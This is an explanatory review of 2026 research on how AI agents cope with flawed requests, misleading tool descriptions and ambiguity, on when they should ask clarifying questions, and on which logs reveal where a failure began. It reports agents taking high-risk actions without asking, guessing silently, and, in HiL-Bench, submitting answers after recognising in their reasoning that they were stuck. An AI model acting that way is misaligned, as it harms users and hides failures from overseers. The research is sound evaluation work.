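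The small number of tasks makes the figures for single models unreliable. Qwen3.8-Max's relative loss of 40.8%, for example, is measured from only three successes on the 25 clean Toolathlon tasks. A model that was lucky in its single clean run of each task will also look fragile afterwards. Luck can't plausibly explain V4 Flash's 41-point fall, but it could explain many of the smaller differences. The researchers used the 25 of 79 Toolathlon tasks for which they could complete all the runs within their computing budget, so the tasks aren't a random sample.

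Among the five models with complete results for every combination, the most harmful kind of damage depended on the type of work. On APEX-Agents, damage to the procedures did the most harm, and irrelevant additions were the most harmful kind of damage, though several combinations were almost equally bad. On Toolathlon, removing information from the request was by far the most harmful. This supports the main result of RUT-Bench, here in a setting where the agent could have asked for the missing information. A shop whose agent follows long written policies might still learn more from tests that make the policy unclear than from tests that make the customer's request unclear.

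One APEX-Agents task shows how such a failure happens. The agent has to calculate how much value an acquisition adds for the buyer. The stock market values the buyer at 17.1 times its yearly earnings, and the buyer pays 4.5 times earnings for a company that earns $466 million. The correct answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about $5,872 million. In the damaged version, the plan carried over from earlier conversation no longer includes the 17.1, although the figure appears twice in a slide deck the agent can open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings and didn't ask the user for the missing number. It calculated 4.5 × 466 and reported $2,097 million, which is the purchase price.

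Xu and colleagues read 30 complete traces in which DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded on the clean version of a task and failed on the damaged one. In 27 traces, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. In two it briefly expressed doubt, and in one it identified a problem and gave up. It never suspected that an instruction, the context or a tool's output was unreliable. The most common first error, in 13 traces, was to accept a wrong value and use it in later steps. The traces cover only 13 tasks and one unusually fragile model, and they exclude cases where the agent recovered, so they don't show how often agents notice damaged inputs. They do show that operators can't rely on an agent's expressions of doubt to find such failures.

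Defects can make even successful runs more expensive. In successful runs on damaged inputs, one model, Hunyuan-3-High, used an average of 73% more tokens, the units of text that models process and providers usually charge for. The median hardly changed, so a few very long runs caused the increase. In some of these, the agent kept guessing how to call a tool that did not match its description.

For the same model, rewriting a tool's description lowered success by 21 points, while removing a tool or adding a fake one each lowered it by about five. Xu and colleagues point out that a false description leaves the tool working and raises no error, while a missing tool is easy to notice. There were only 19 to 23 edits of each kind, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain.

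### Contradictions look worse when the user can answer

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to RUT-Bench about which defects in requests do the most harm. It tested 24 models on τ²-bench and on VitaBench, which has tasks such as food delivery and travel booking, and altered either the user's side of the conversation or the results that tools returned. Among the changes to the user's side, contradictory instructions did the most harm, while ambiguous ones caused only minor drops in performance.

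One likely reason is that the agent could ask for the missing information. The tasks on both tests are conversations with a simulated user. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a related paper that evaluates agents on AgentNoiseBench, names GPT-4.1 as the model that plays this user. If a simulated customer leaves out the order number, the agent can ask for it, or the customer may mention it later. A contradiction is harder to repair because each half looks like a valid instruction, and the agent may act on one before it sees any reason to ask.

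This explanation fits AgentPerturb less well. Its simulated user would also have answered questions, but missing information was still the worst defect on Toolathlon. The type of agent may matter. A customer-service agent talks to the user throughout the task, while the agents in AgentPerturb ran in Codex, which is built to complete long tasks with little conversation. An agent that rarely asks questions benefits little from a user who would answer them. Nobody has run the same underspecified requests with and without a responsive user across these tests, so this is a guess.

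AgentNoiseBench also overstates how much typical users' flawed requests hurt agents' performance. The researchers repeatedly adjusted the instructions for generating flawed messages and tool results to make OpenAI's o3 model fail as often as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. Real customers don't word their requests to make the agent fail, so the measured losses are closer to a bad case than an average one. The ranking of defects could also depend on what happened to confuse o3.

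Even so, flawed requests lowered success rates less than flawed tool results did. Altering the user's side generally lowered success by about 10%, compared with 20–30% for altering tool results. GPT-5.2, for example, completed 81% of the τ²-bench tasks under normal conditions, 72% with a difficult user and 61% with unreliable tools. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often use its general knowledge of language to repair a vague sentence, but cannot recover a fact that a tool failed to return.

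Part of the weakness may come from training on tidy examples. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on a mixture of clean tasks and tasks with flawed requests and tool results. Its success rate on the altered retail tasks was 43.2%, compared with 37.7% after the same kind of training on clean tasks only. It also improved on the standard, unaltered tests. The experiment changed requests and tool results together, so the gain from training on flawed requests alone is unknown.

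### Does bad writing itself do harm?

Many underspecified requests are also badly written, so it is easy to blame poor spelling for failures caused by missing information. In RealSWE, a casual style alone made little difference to coding agents, but the rewritten requests contained no typos, so this result doesn't show how typos affect agents.

AgentPerturb includes typing errors in its category of "incorrect" requests, a label that misleadingly suggests false statements. The instructions for these requests call for recognisable typos, words that sound alike, changes of capital letters and self-corrections, and they forbid changes to numbers, dates or names that would alter the answer. On Toolathlon, such requests did far less damage than requests with information removed. This agrees with the view in *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025), a paper on patients' descriptions of their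 symptoms, that language models handle slang and typos better than earlier software did but can be misled by inconsistent or irrelevant details.

The main evidence that bad writing does harm comes from medicine. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took patients' messages from an online forum and a set of artificial cancer cases, and altered them in nine ways that were not supposed to change the medical content. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered each message. The smaller Llama 3 model then recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage the condition at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or other resource.

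To allow for variation between runs, the researchers subtracted the rate at which advice changed when they repeated the original message. The table shows the remainder, in percentage points, for the advice about managing at home.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed towards managing at home | Wrongly changed towards managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
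| Extra white space | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

Typos made the advice less consistent but barely moved it towards less care. Slangy or dramatic language did more harm on every measure in the table. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* overstates the result by describing it as a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage for all nine kinds of change. In the paper, the average was about seven points for advice that changed in either direction and 4.6 points for the shift towards managing at home.

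The study's other experiment seems to show a larger effect of typos. In simulated consultations based on medical exam cases, typos lowered diagnostic accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, depending on the format. But all seven changes tested lowered accuracy by about 5 to 9 points, including swapping the patient's gender in cases where it was medically irrelevant. Such different changes seem unlikely to be almost equally harmful, so something the altered cases shared, such as a processing step, may have caused part of the loss. Running unaltered cases through the same steps a second time would help rule this out.

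The effects also varied by patient group. The models made about 7% more errors for women than for men when the message contained extra white space. Gourabathina and colleagues report that overall accuracy on the patients' messages did not change even though some errors became more common, so the average again did not show that one group of users had worse results.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, compares models with doctors. The study collected 7,356 judgements from ten physicians and tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on unaltered cases, at 91.7% against 90.5%. When a language model rewrote the patient's message in colourful language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9.

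A dramatic rewrite might change the medical picture, because a patient who calls the pain unbearable is giving information about its severity. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the majority of physicians gave the same recommendation for both versions. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0. The physicians' accuracy changed by only 0.8 points on these cases, but this comparison is unfair to the models because the researchers chose the cases for the physicians' consistency.

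The two studies found errors in opposite directions. In the 2025 study, altered messages led models to recommend less care. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and altered messages often made this worse. The studies tested different models on different sets of cases and used different models to rewrite the messages, so the reason for the reversal is unclear. Both support the claim that a patient's tone can change a model's advice, but they don't support a general rule about the direction of the change.

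The medical and coding results may conflict less than they appear to. Whether a patient should stay at home is a yes-or-no question and often a close call, so a small change in wording can change the answer. A coding agent can correct its first impression by running the program and reading the error. If this explains the difference, bad writing should matter most where an agent has to judge from the message alone, such as when it decides whether a complaint is urgent.

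The evidence on typos in medicine is also old, because the 2025 study used models that are now several generations behind and the follow-up did not test typos. Neither study tested dialect. Both used software to alter the messages, so the changes may not resemble the mistakes people make when they are tired, in pain or writing in a second language. An operator can test its own agent more directly by taking badly written requests from its logs, correcting only the spelling and grammar, and running both versions several times.

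## Do agents ask or guess when a request is unclear?

When a customer with two open orders writes "cancel my order pls", the agent can look for evidence of which order she means, ask her, or pick one. RUT-Bench doesn't show how often asking would help, because its agents apparently could not get answers. Other tests supply a simulated user who knows the missing details and reveals them if the agent asks. (How closely such users resemble real ones is a separate problem.)

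### Noticing, asking and using the answer

To handle an unclear request well, an agent has to notice that something is missing, ask a question that obtains it, and use the answer. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) examined these abilities separately. It used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified into vague summaries and gave the full issues to a simulated user.

To test whether agents notice unclear requests, they gave each agent either a full issue or a summary and said that it could ask questions if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions for 44% of the summaries and asked needless questions for 8% of the full issues. When the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success, these rates fell to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions, whatever the prompt. With the stronger prompt, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions for 94% of the summaries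 but also for 93% of the full issues, so its questions were not evidence that it had noticed which requests were unclear. The researchers counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so they may have missed some later ones.

In another experiment, the agents had to ask the user questions. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six per task and Claude Sonnet 4 about four, but they got similar amounts of information. Claude explored the code first and asked only for what it could not find there. Qwen also had trouble using the answers. After the user named the files to change, it searched the code for them again.

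A test made only of clear requests measures none of these abilities. The agent has nothing to notice, and a question can only cause delay, so an agent that never asks loses nothing. Deleting details from the requests is not enough if the grader checks only the final result. Suppose a customer has two orders and asks to cancel one without saying which. One agent cancels the top order on the list, while another asks her which one she means. If she meant the top one, the database ends up the same and both agents pass. If each order is equally likely to be the right one, the agent that guesses will still score 50%.

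But an agent can sometimes resolve an unclear request without asking or guessing. It might look up both orders, find that one has already shipped, and cancel the other. In CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants, the agent should resolve an ambiguity by itself where possible and ask the user only when necessary, according to *TRACE* (2026). *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) reports that even frontier models consistently solved fewer than half of these ambiguous tasks because they acted too early. A tester has to read the trace as well as the score to tell whether an agent worked out the right answer or guessed it.

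### Repeated searching did not replace asking

DiscoBench tests agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) wrote 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that each require a chain of facts. They then made one to three links in each chain ambiguous or false, for a total of 463 defects.

One question is about a game by the studio Pathea Games that "won an award", which fits two of its games, *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. If the agent asks, the simulated user replies that the award was a bronze prize at a particular contest, which identifies *Sandrock*. An agent that guesses *Portia* can still find a publisher and continue, so it gets no sign that it is researching the wrong game.

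The table shows the percentage of questions that five models answered correctly with and without the ambiguity.

| Model | Ambiguous | Unambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 43.1 | 71.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.5 | 74.4 |
| Hunyuan 3.0 Preview | 16.1 | 45.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 16.1 | 42.9 |

Accuracy was 27 to 40 points lower on the ambiguous questions, although the agents could have asked for clarification. A prompt that warned of possible ambiguity raised the average accuracy of ten models only slightly, from 28.6% to 33.7%.

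Tao and colleagues then looked at 146 ambiguous steps that nine of the models all reached. When agents searched and then asked, they got past the step 93.4% of the time. When they guessed, they got past it 56.5% of the time after at most three searches and 51.9% of the time after more than three. The models searched and then asked at only 23% to 55% of the steps.

Repeated searching therefore did slightly worse than a quick guess, but the searching may not have caused the failures. Agents probably search longest on the hardest steps, and one of the nine models did better with repeated searching than with a quick guess. The large gap between asking and guessing is more informative. A search engine can find every award-winning game by the studio, but it has no record of which one the user had in mind. Tao and colleagues suggest that agents that keep searching have often already found several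 candidates but fail to ask the user which one they meant.

Lucky guesses can also raise an agent's score. DiscoBench counts a step as passed if the agent overlooked the ambiguity but happened to answer correctly, as agents did at more than half of the steps where they guessed.

Noticing and asking were separate abilities here too. When Qwen3.6 Max asked a question, it was the right one 95% of the time. But it asked only about once in every 14 tasks, and it correctly answered just 12.3% of the questions it was given. MiniMax M2.7 asked almost nine times as often, but its questions led to progress only 61% of the time.

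### Which gaps can an agent fill by itself?

An agent can often fill a gap in a request without help, and a test should not reward it for asking in those cases. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from existing tasks to see how agents responded. The tasks came from SWE-Bench Pro, MCP-Atlas (which tests tool use) and TheAgentCompany (which simulates office work). A language model split each task description into pieces, estimated how critical and how guessable each piece was, and assigned it to one of four dimensions.

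| Dimension | What becomes unclear | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce | "Write the summary." (For whom? How long?) |
| Constraint | Which rules or limits apply | "Book a reasonable flight." (What is the budget?) |
| Input | Which data, file or system to use | "Use the latest dataset." (Which one?) |
| Context | Background knowledge | "Send the report to the team." (Which team?) |

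The researchers deleted one or two pieces from each task description and had agents attempt each shortened variant several times. They labelled a variant outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded and the end results varied, and benign if every attempt succeeded. They discarded variants in which the deletion had created another complete task, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users". The published set has 285 variants, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

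These labels are based on what agents did rather than on someone's opinion about which details matter, but they depend on the model and the number of attempts. For example, an agent that solves a task a quarter of the time will fail all three attempts 42% of the time, which would make a divergent variant look outcome-critical. A stronger model might also infer details that these models could not. An operator who uses this method should therefore repeat the trials with its own agent.

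On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all 100 original tasks in at least one of three attempts. This was expected, because the researchers had kept only tasks that this model and two others could solve. It solved 47 of the shortened tasks without help and 78 when it could ask questions. That gain of 31 tasks does not depend on how the researchers selected the tasks.

The SWE-Bench Pro results show how testing without a user can lead to choosing the wrong model. Without help, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the shortened tasks and GPT-5.2 solved 69%. When the models could ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and solved 91% of the tasks. Claude asked in only 11% of attempts, and its score did not improve.

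Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" can be harder for agents than leaving the detail out entirely, because agents often make a confident but wrong assumption about what the phrase means. Requests from real users probably contain many such phrases.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

LHAW removes details from the opening request, but an agent may discover a gap only after it has started. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) therefore planted three to five "blockers", or pieces of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information, in each of 300 tasks. Half the tasks involve coding and half involve writing SQL database queries. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops", but nothing in the database defines "quick".

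The researchers kept a task only if agents that could not ask questions passed it at most 5% of the time, which nearly rules out lucky guesses. They also checked that reading the task carefully was not enough to find the blockers. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers in the SQL tasks when it could explore the database and 11% when it could not.

The score for asking, Ask-F1, combines two measures:

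precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. The table gives results in percent, and a task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks | Model | Passed with all details | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
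|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| SQL | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| SQL | GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| SQL | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |
| Coding | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
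| Coding | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |

The pass rates are lower than they would be if each request had only one blocker, because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers will resolve all four in only 14% of attempts. Recall is a better measure of whether agents notice and ask, and on the coding tasks every model resolved less than 40% of the blockers. Precision may be too harsh, because a sensible question counts as irrelevant if it matches no blocker on the researchers' list.

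According to the paper's failure analysis, the GPT models mostly worked from wrong beliefs without detecting any gap, while Claude sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. This happened in 45% of its failures in one category on the SQL tasks when it could not ask for help, and in about 40% when it could.

Training can improve how agents handle unclear requests. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B with a reward for each relevant question and a smaller penalty for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model then asked better questions and passed more tasks. Training on SQL tasks alone also improved its questions on coding tasks, so it probably learned more than which details are typically missing from database requests.

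### What questions cost

Every question interrupts the user, and the work may stop until the user answers. In LHAW, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 97% of its attempts on MCP-Atlas. A language model reviewed the runs from all three sets of tasks in which GPT-5.2 had asked something, and flagged 38% of those runs for needless questions. Users who get such questions may stop trusting the agent or decide it would be quicker to do the work themselves.

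Pu and colleagues also changed one note in the instructions to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when the note described a user who was waiting to answer, but 124 when it described a busy executive. It also got less of the work right with the busy executive, as its average score for partial progress fell from 64.9% to 56.0%.

Asking causes more delay when one person supervises several agents, because a question from one agent holds up the answers to the others. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model this situation mathematically in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*. In their model, an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, since it can continue that work while it waits. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. They assume that every answer is correct, so the model doesn't include the effects of a mistaken reply.

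A question asked late in a run may not help much. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* by inserting the missing information at fixed points in runs of 84 LHAW variants. For MCP-Atlas tasks with an unclear goal, the success rate was 78% if the information arrived 10% of the way through, 50% if it arrived at 30%, and 40% if it never arrived. Information about inputs remained useful until about halfway. The groups were small, but the pattern makes sense because an agent that has misunderstood the goal has to redo most of its work. In separate sessions where agents chose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first questions from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came, on average, 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively.

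Letting an agent ask questions can even make it fail. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that allowing questions helped in tasks on operating systems and databases, where the agent can inspect the system. Qwen3's success rate on requests with faulty or missing parameters rose from 45% to 68%. But in tasks where the agent could only call outside services, allowing questions lowered success rates, by about 25 percentage points for ambiguously worded requests. Some agents stopped following the strict format for tool calls once they could converse, and others gave up when a service returned an ordinary error. Better software around the model might prevent both problems, but an operator who lets an agent ask questions should retest it on clean requests.

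### When should an agent ask?

An agent should ask when the expected loss from guessing exceeds the cost of asking:

probability that the guess is wrong × loss if it is wrong > cost of asking

Suppose the shop's agent is 80% sure that the customer means order 4471. Cancelling the wrong order would cost $30 in refunds, staff time and lost goodwill, while answering a question would take time and patience worth $1 to the customer. The expected loss from guessing is 0.2 × $30 = $6, so the agent should ask. If the customer only wants a copy of her receipt, sending the wrong one might cost $2. The expected loss from guessing is then 0.2 × $2 = $0.40, so the agent should send the likelier receipt. The agent is equally unsure in both cases, so a rule based only on confidence, such as "ask when less than 90% sure", would make the wrong choice in one of them.

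The customer may also answer wrongly. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that remember users' preferences, derives a version of the rule that includes this risk in the cost of asking. If 5% of customers name the wrong order, the expected cost of asking is $1 + 0.05 × $30 = $2.50, still much less than the $6 expected loss from guessing. But if the agent were 93% sure, guessing would be better, with an expected loss of $2.10.

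The loss from a wrong guess also depends on whether the user can correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that accounts for possible later corrections. It outperformed the alternatives tested while asking fewer questions. A coding agent whose user reviews every change can therefore guess more freely than an agent that issues refunds.

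In practice, the agent has to estimate these quantities. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had a language model estimate how likely each possible intention was and how the user's answer would change those estimates. The agent asked only if the expected gain exceeded a set penalty for asking. Across a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. However, it depends on the model listing the right possibilities. If the agent never discovers the customer's second order, it will estimate a near-zero probability of error and not ask.

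Agents don't seem to become careful enough when the stakes are high. In about 70% of Drift-Bench cases where the request contained false assumptions or lacked necessary values, agents took a high-risk action without first asking an effective question or refusing. This measure doesn't account for whether an agent checked the facts itself, so some of those actions may have been reasonable.

### What the log has to show

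Suppose the agent cancels order 4471 and the customer complains that she meant the other one. To find out what went wrong, an engineer needs to know whether the agent asked which order she meant. If it asked, the log should include the exact question, the step at which it asked, and her reply or a note that she never replied. If it didn't ask, the log should include the order it assumed she meant and any other candidates it had found. The engineer can then tell whether the agent never looked up the second order, saw both and picked the first, or asked and then ignored the answer.

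The assumption is the hardest part to record because the agent may never state it, but the tool call shows the value the agent used. For example, if the request doesn't identify an order, the lookup returns two, and the agent cancels order 4471, then the agent assumed the user meant that order, unless something else in the context pointed to it. The operator can also require the agent to list its assumptions in a short field before any action that is hard to undo. The list may not reflect the model's real reasons, but an engineer can compare it with the rest of the trace.

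The operator should keep these records for successful runs too. A lucky guess produces no complaint, so an operator that examines only failures will not learn how often its agent guesses.

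## Which records show where a failure began?

Failure attribution means finding the component and the step at which a failed run went wrong. For example, an engineer does this to find out why the shop's agent cancelled the wrong one of a customer's two orders. A component is a part of the system with its own job, such as the search, the planner or the check that runs before a payment. Many studies of attribution use multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles share one task and each agent counts as a component.

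### Origin, first visible effect and final symptom

An error often becomes visible only after the step that introduced it. Suppose the customer wrote that she still needs her lamp. At step 3 the agent finds both orders and chooses number 4471, which is the origin of the failure. At step 4 the cancellation tool returns "4471, desk lamp, cancelled". This is the first visible effect, because the result conflicts with her message. At step 6 the agent tells her that everything is done, and her complaint about that reply is the final symptom. An engineer who works backwards from the complaint reaches the tool's result before the agent's choice, although the tool did what the agent requested.

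*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces a real case of this kind. One agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16 a second agent compared two rankings and left out *Demon Slayer*, although the table listed it in tenth place. At step 19 the system answered that the rankings had five films in common instead of six. An engineer can trace the error to step 16, rather than to the retrieval at step 12, only because the log contains the table.

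The three points can be many steps apart. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs of coding agents that work through a command line. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7, and half had passed the point after which the agent never recovered by about step 12. But it took until about step 16 for half of them to show any observable sign of trouble. (Claude Opus 4.6 drafted these labels before two people reviewed them, so the reviewers' high agreement may partly reflect the shared draft.)

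In longer runs, an error can go uncorrected through several checks. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, and the median run continued for 48 steps after the one where the failure began. In one run, a travel-planning agent recorded nightly hotel prices as the price for a two-night stay. A later step corrected an unrelated mistake in the food budget but left the hotel total unchanged.

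Later steps can also look worse in the log than the step where the failure began. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that clicked the wrong link at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page and spent the following steps on failed attempts to recover. The wrong click looks harmless in the log, while the retries are full of errors. The researchers call this "downstream contamination" and argue that it leads methods that score each step separately to place the start of the failure too late.

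### Component accuracy and step accuracy

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition of a decisive error. An action in a failed run is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one, and letting the run continue from there, would make the run succeed. Several steps can meet this definition, as *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also notes, so the convention is to choose the earliest.

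The same researchers built Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run by reading the logs, without rerunning anything. This took them about 84 hours in total, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

Two scores measure how well a method reproduces such labels:

component accuracy = runs where the method names the right component / all runs

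step accuracy = runs where the method names the exact step / all runs

Component accuracy is easier to achieve than step accuracy because one component may act dozens of times in a run. It can also make a method look better than it is when most failures come from the same component. In LongRCA Bench, always naming the component that fails most often in each type of task would be right 40.3% of the time, while the best method that Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested scored 51.1%. Knowing the component narrows an engineer's search to one set of instructions or one tool, and knowing the step shows what to change.

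In the original Who&When experiments, a language model, often called a judge in this role, read each log and named the component and step responsible for the failure. The best accuracy was 53.5% for components and 14.2% for steps. The models were from early 2025, but the logs may also have lowered accuracy because they contained what each agent wrote and not the full context it received.

### What an auditor loses without the inputs

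Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, tested how much the missing inputs matter. They recorded 220 failed runs from three systems. Captain-Agent assembles a new team of agents for each task, Magentic-One has a fixed team under one coordinator, and SWE-Agent is a single coding agent. Software between each system and its language model saved every request and response. The dataset, TraceElephant, also includes each system's instructions, tools, design documents and code, which the researchers call metadata.

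The best method that used only the trace let a judge browse it and open the input and output of any step. The table shows the method's accuracy in percent as the researchers removed records.

| Records available to the judge | Component accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66 | 30 |
| No metadata | 57 | 23 |
| No inputs | 56 | 19 |
| Neither | 54 | 17 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that finding the step depends more on complete records than finding the component does, because full traces raised step accuracy by 76% and component accuracy by 22% in relative terms. In percentage points, the gains were almost the same (13 and 12). The relative gain for steps is larger because step accuracy started much lower. Losing both kinds of record reduced accuracy by less than the sum of the two separate losses, probably because the records overlap. For example, an agent's instructions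 appear in both the metadata and every input.

The inputs matter because a list of outputs shows the order of events but not what each component received. If the shop's agent refuses a refund just after a search, an engineer with only the outputs can't tell whether the refund policy reached the model. The agent may have ignored the policy, or the program may have cut it from the context to save space. The engineer would need to improve the instructions in the first case and repair the program in the second. Chen and colleagues reviewed the 184 Who&When cases for this problem and judged that in at least 21% of them, developers could not reliably find the cause from the outputs.

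The researchers also let a method check its guesses by rerunning part of the task. It proposed up to three steps where the mistake might have occurred, restarted the system at each one with a hint to avoid the supposed mistake, and checked whether the next three steps improved. This raised average step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or six more correct answers in 220 runs. A gain this small could be luck. Because the method never ran a task to the end, it could show that the agent's behaviour improved at that point, but not that the task would have succeeded.

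All these figures come from judges that were given the correct answer to the task or, for coding tasks, told whether the software tests had passed. Without this information, the browsing method's step accuracy was 26.1%. An operator often lacks this information, unless the customer's complaint makes clear what should have happened. The default judge was GPT-4o, an old model, and a stronger one might infer more from incomplete records.

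Step accuracy also varied with where in the run the failure began. For Magentic-One, it was 8% when the failure began early, 19% when it began in the middle and 52% when it began late. Most of that system's failures began early.

### Which fields point to the origin?

Removing all inputs at once doesn't show which parts of them an auditor needs. Zhu and Pu (2026) examined this in *TelemetrySuffBench* with artificial traces. They planted the faults themselves, so they knew exactly where each one began. The 312 traces, 216 with a fault and 96 clean, come from simulated workflows that update one record, such as a ticket, document or order.

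Each fault works the same way. The task concerns record A, but one of nine components selects a reference that belongs to record B. The reference is valid, so it causes no error at first. Several steps later, the system looks up the reference and gets B, a tool successfully updates B, and a final check reports that the wrong record changed. Each faulty trace has a counterpart that differs only in the component and step where the wrong reference entered.

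Zhu and Pu asked five models to detect whether a run contained a fault and to name its origin. With the full trace, the models detected nearly every fault and located the exact step in 34% to 97% of cases. They were then given reduced views that kept fields such as event names, status and order but left out most of the content. In three of these views, detection scores were still 99.5% or higher, but step accuracy never exceeded 0.5%. In about 98% or more of their answers, the models blamed the step where the wrong record changed. Logs that let an operator detect every failure may therefore be useless for diagnosis.

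To find out which content matters, the researchers divided the fields into seven groups:

- identity (which component acted, and what kind of event it was)
- decision content (which reference the component selected)
- provenance (which record each reference belongs to, and any documents retrieved)
- relations (which event led to which)
- tool inputs, results and changes of state
- evidence from the final check (the expected and actual record)
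- status and error messages

The table shows the range of step accuracy across the five models, in percent.

| Fields the models could see | Step accuracy |
|---|---|
| All seven groups | 40–100 |
| All except decision content | 0 |
| All except provenance | 9–66 |
| All except relations | 56–100 |
| All except tool inputs, results and state | 81–100 |
| All except evidence from the final check | 40–99 |
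| All except status | 41–100 |
| Identity, decision, provenance and final check | 86–100 |
| The same without identity | 6–62 |
| Tool data, final check and status only | 0 |

Decision content was essential for finding where a failure began, and provenance and identity helped every model. Records of what happened afterwards could not replace them. For the weakest model, Qwen 3.7 Max, removing the tool data raised step accuracy from about 40% to at least 81%, perhaps because it left fewer striking later events to mistake for the start of the failure.

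### Does this hold for real failures?

The twins in each pair differ only in decision content, so removing it makes them identical. No reader could then locate the origin in both, so the highest possible score was 50%. The models scored zero because 98% of their answers named the later step that looked up the reference. The experiment proves that the origin was impossible to identify in these traces without decision content, but this follows from how Zhu and Pu constructed them.

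The importance of the other groups also depends on the fault. Every fault in the main test is a wrong selection by a component, and the tools always work, so the test doesn't show that an operator can discard tool results. If a lookup of order 4471 returns a well-formed record for order 4417, the failure began with the tool result, and an engineer who couldn't see that result would blame the model. Zhu and Pu also tested a second kind of fault, in which a component accepts evidence that it should have questioned. One model located 92% of the origins with the full trace and none without decision content, but this trial had only 25 faults, and the faulty traces again became identical once the decisions were removed.

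One of the three reduced views also has a misleading name. Zhu and Pu call it "OpenTelemetry-compatible", after a common standard for recording what software does. Another view is named after OpenInference, a related set of conventions for AI applications. For these traces, they chose the same narrow set of fields for both views, so the two results count as one. A team that follows either standard can record much more than these fields. The finding is a warning about logs that hold only generic fields, not evidence that either standard is inadequate.

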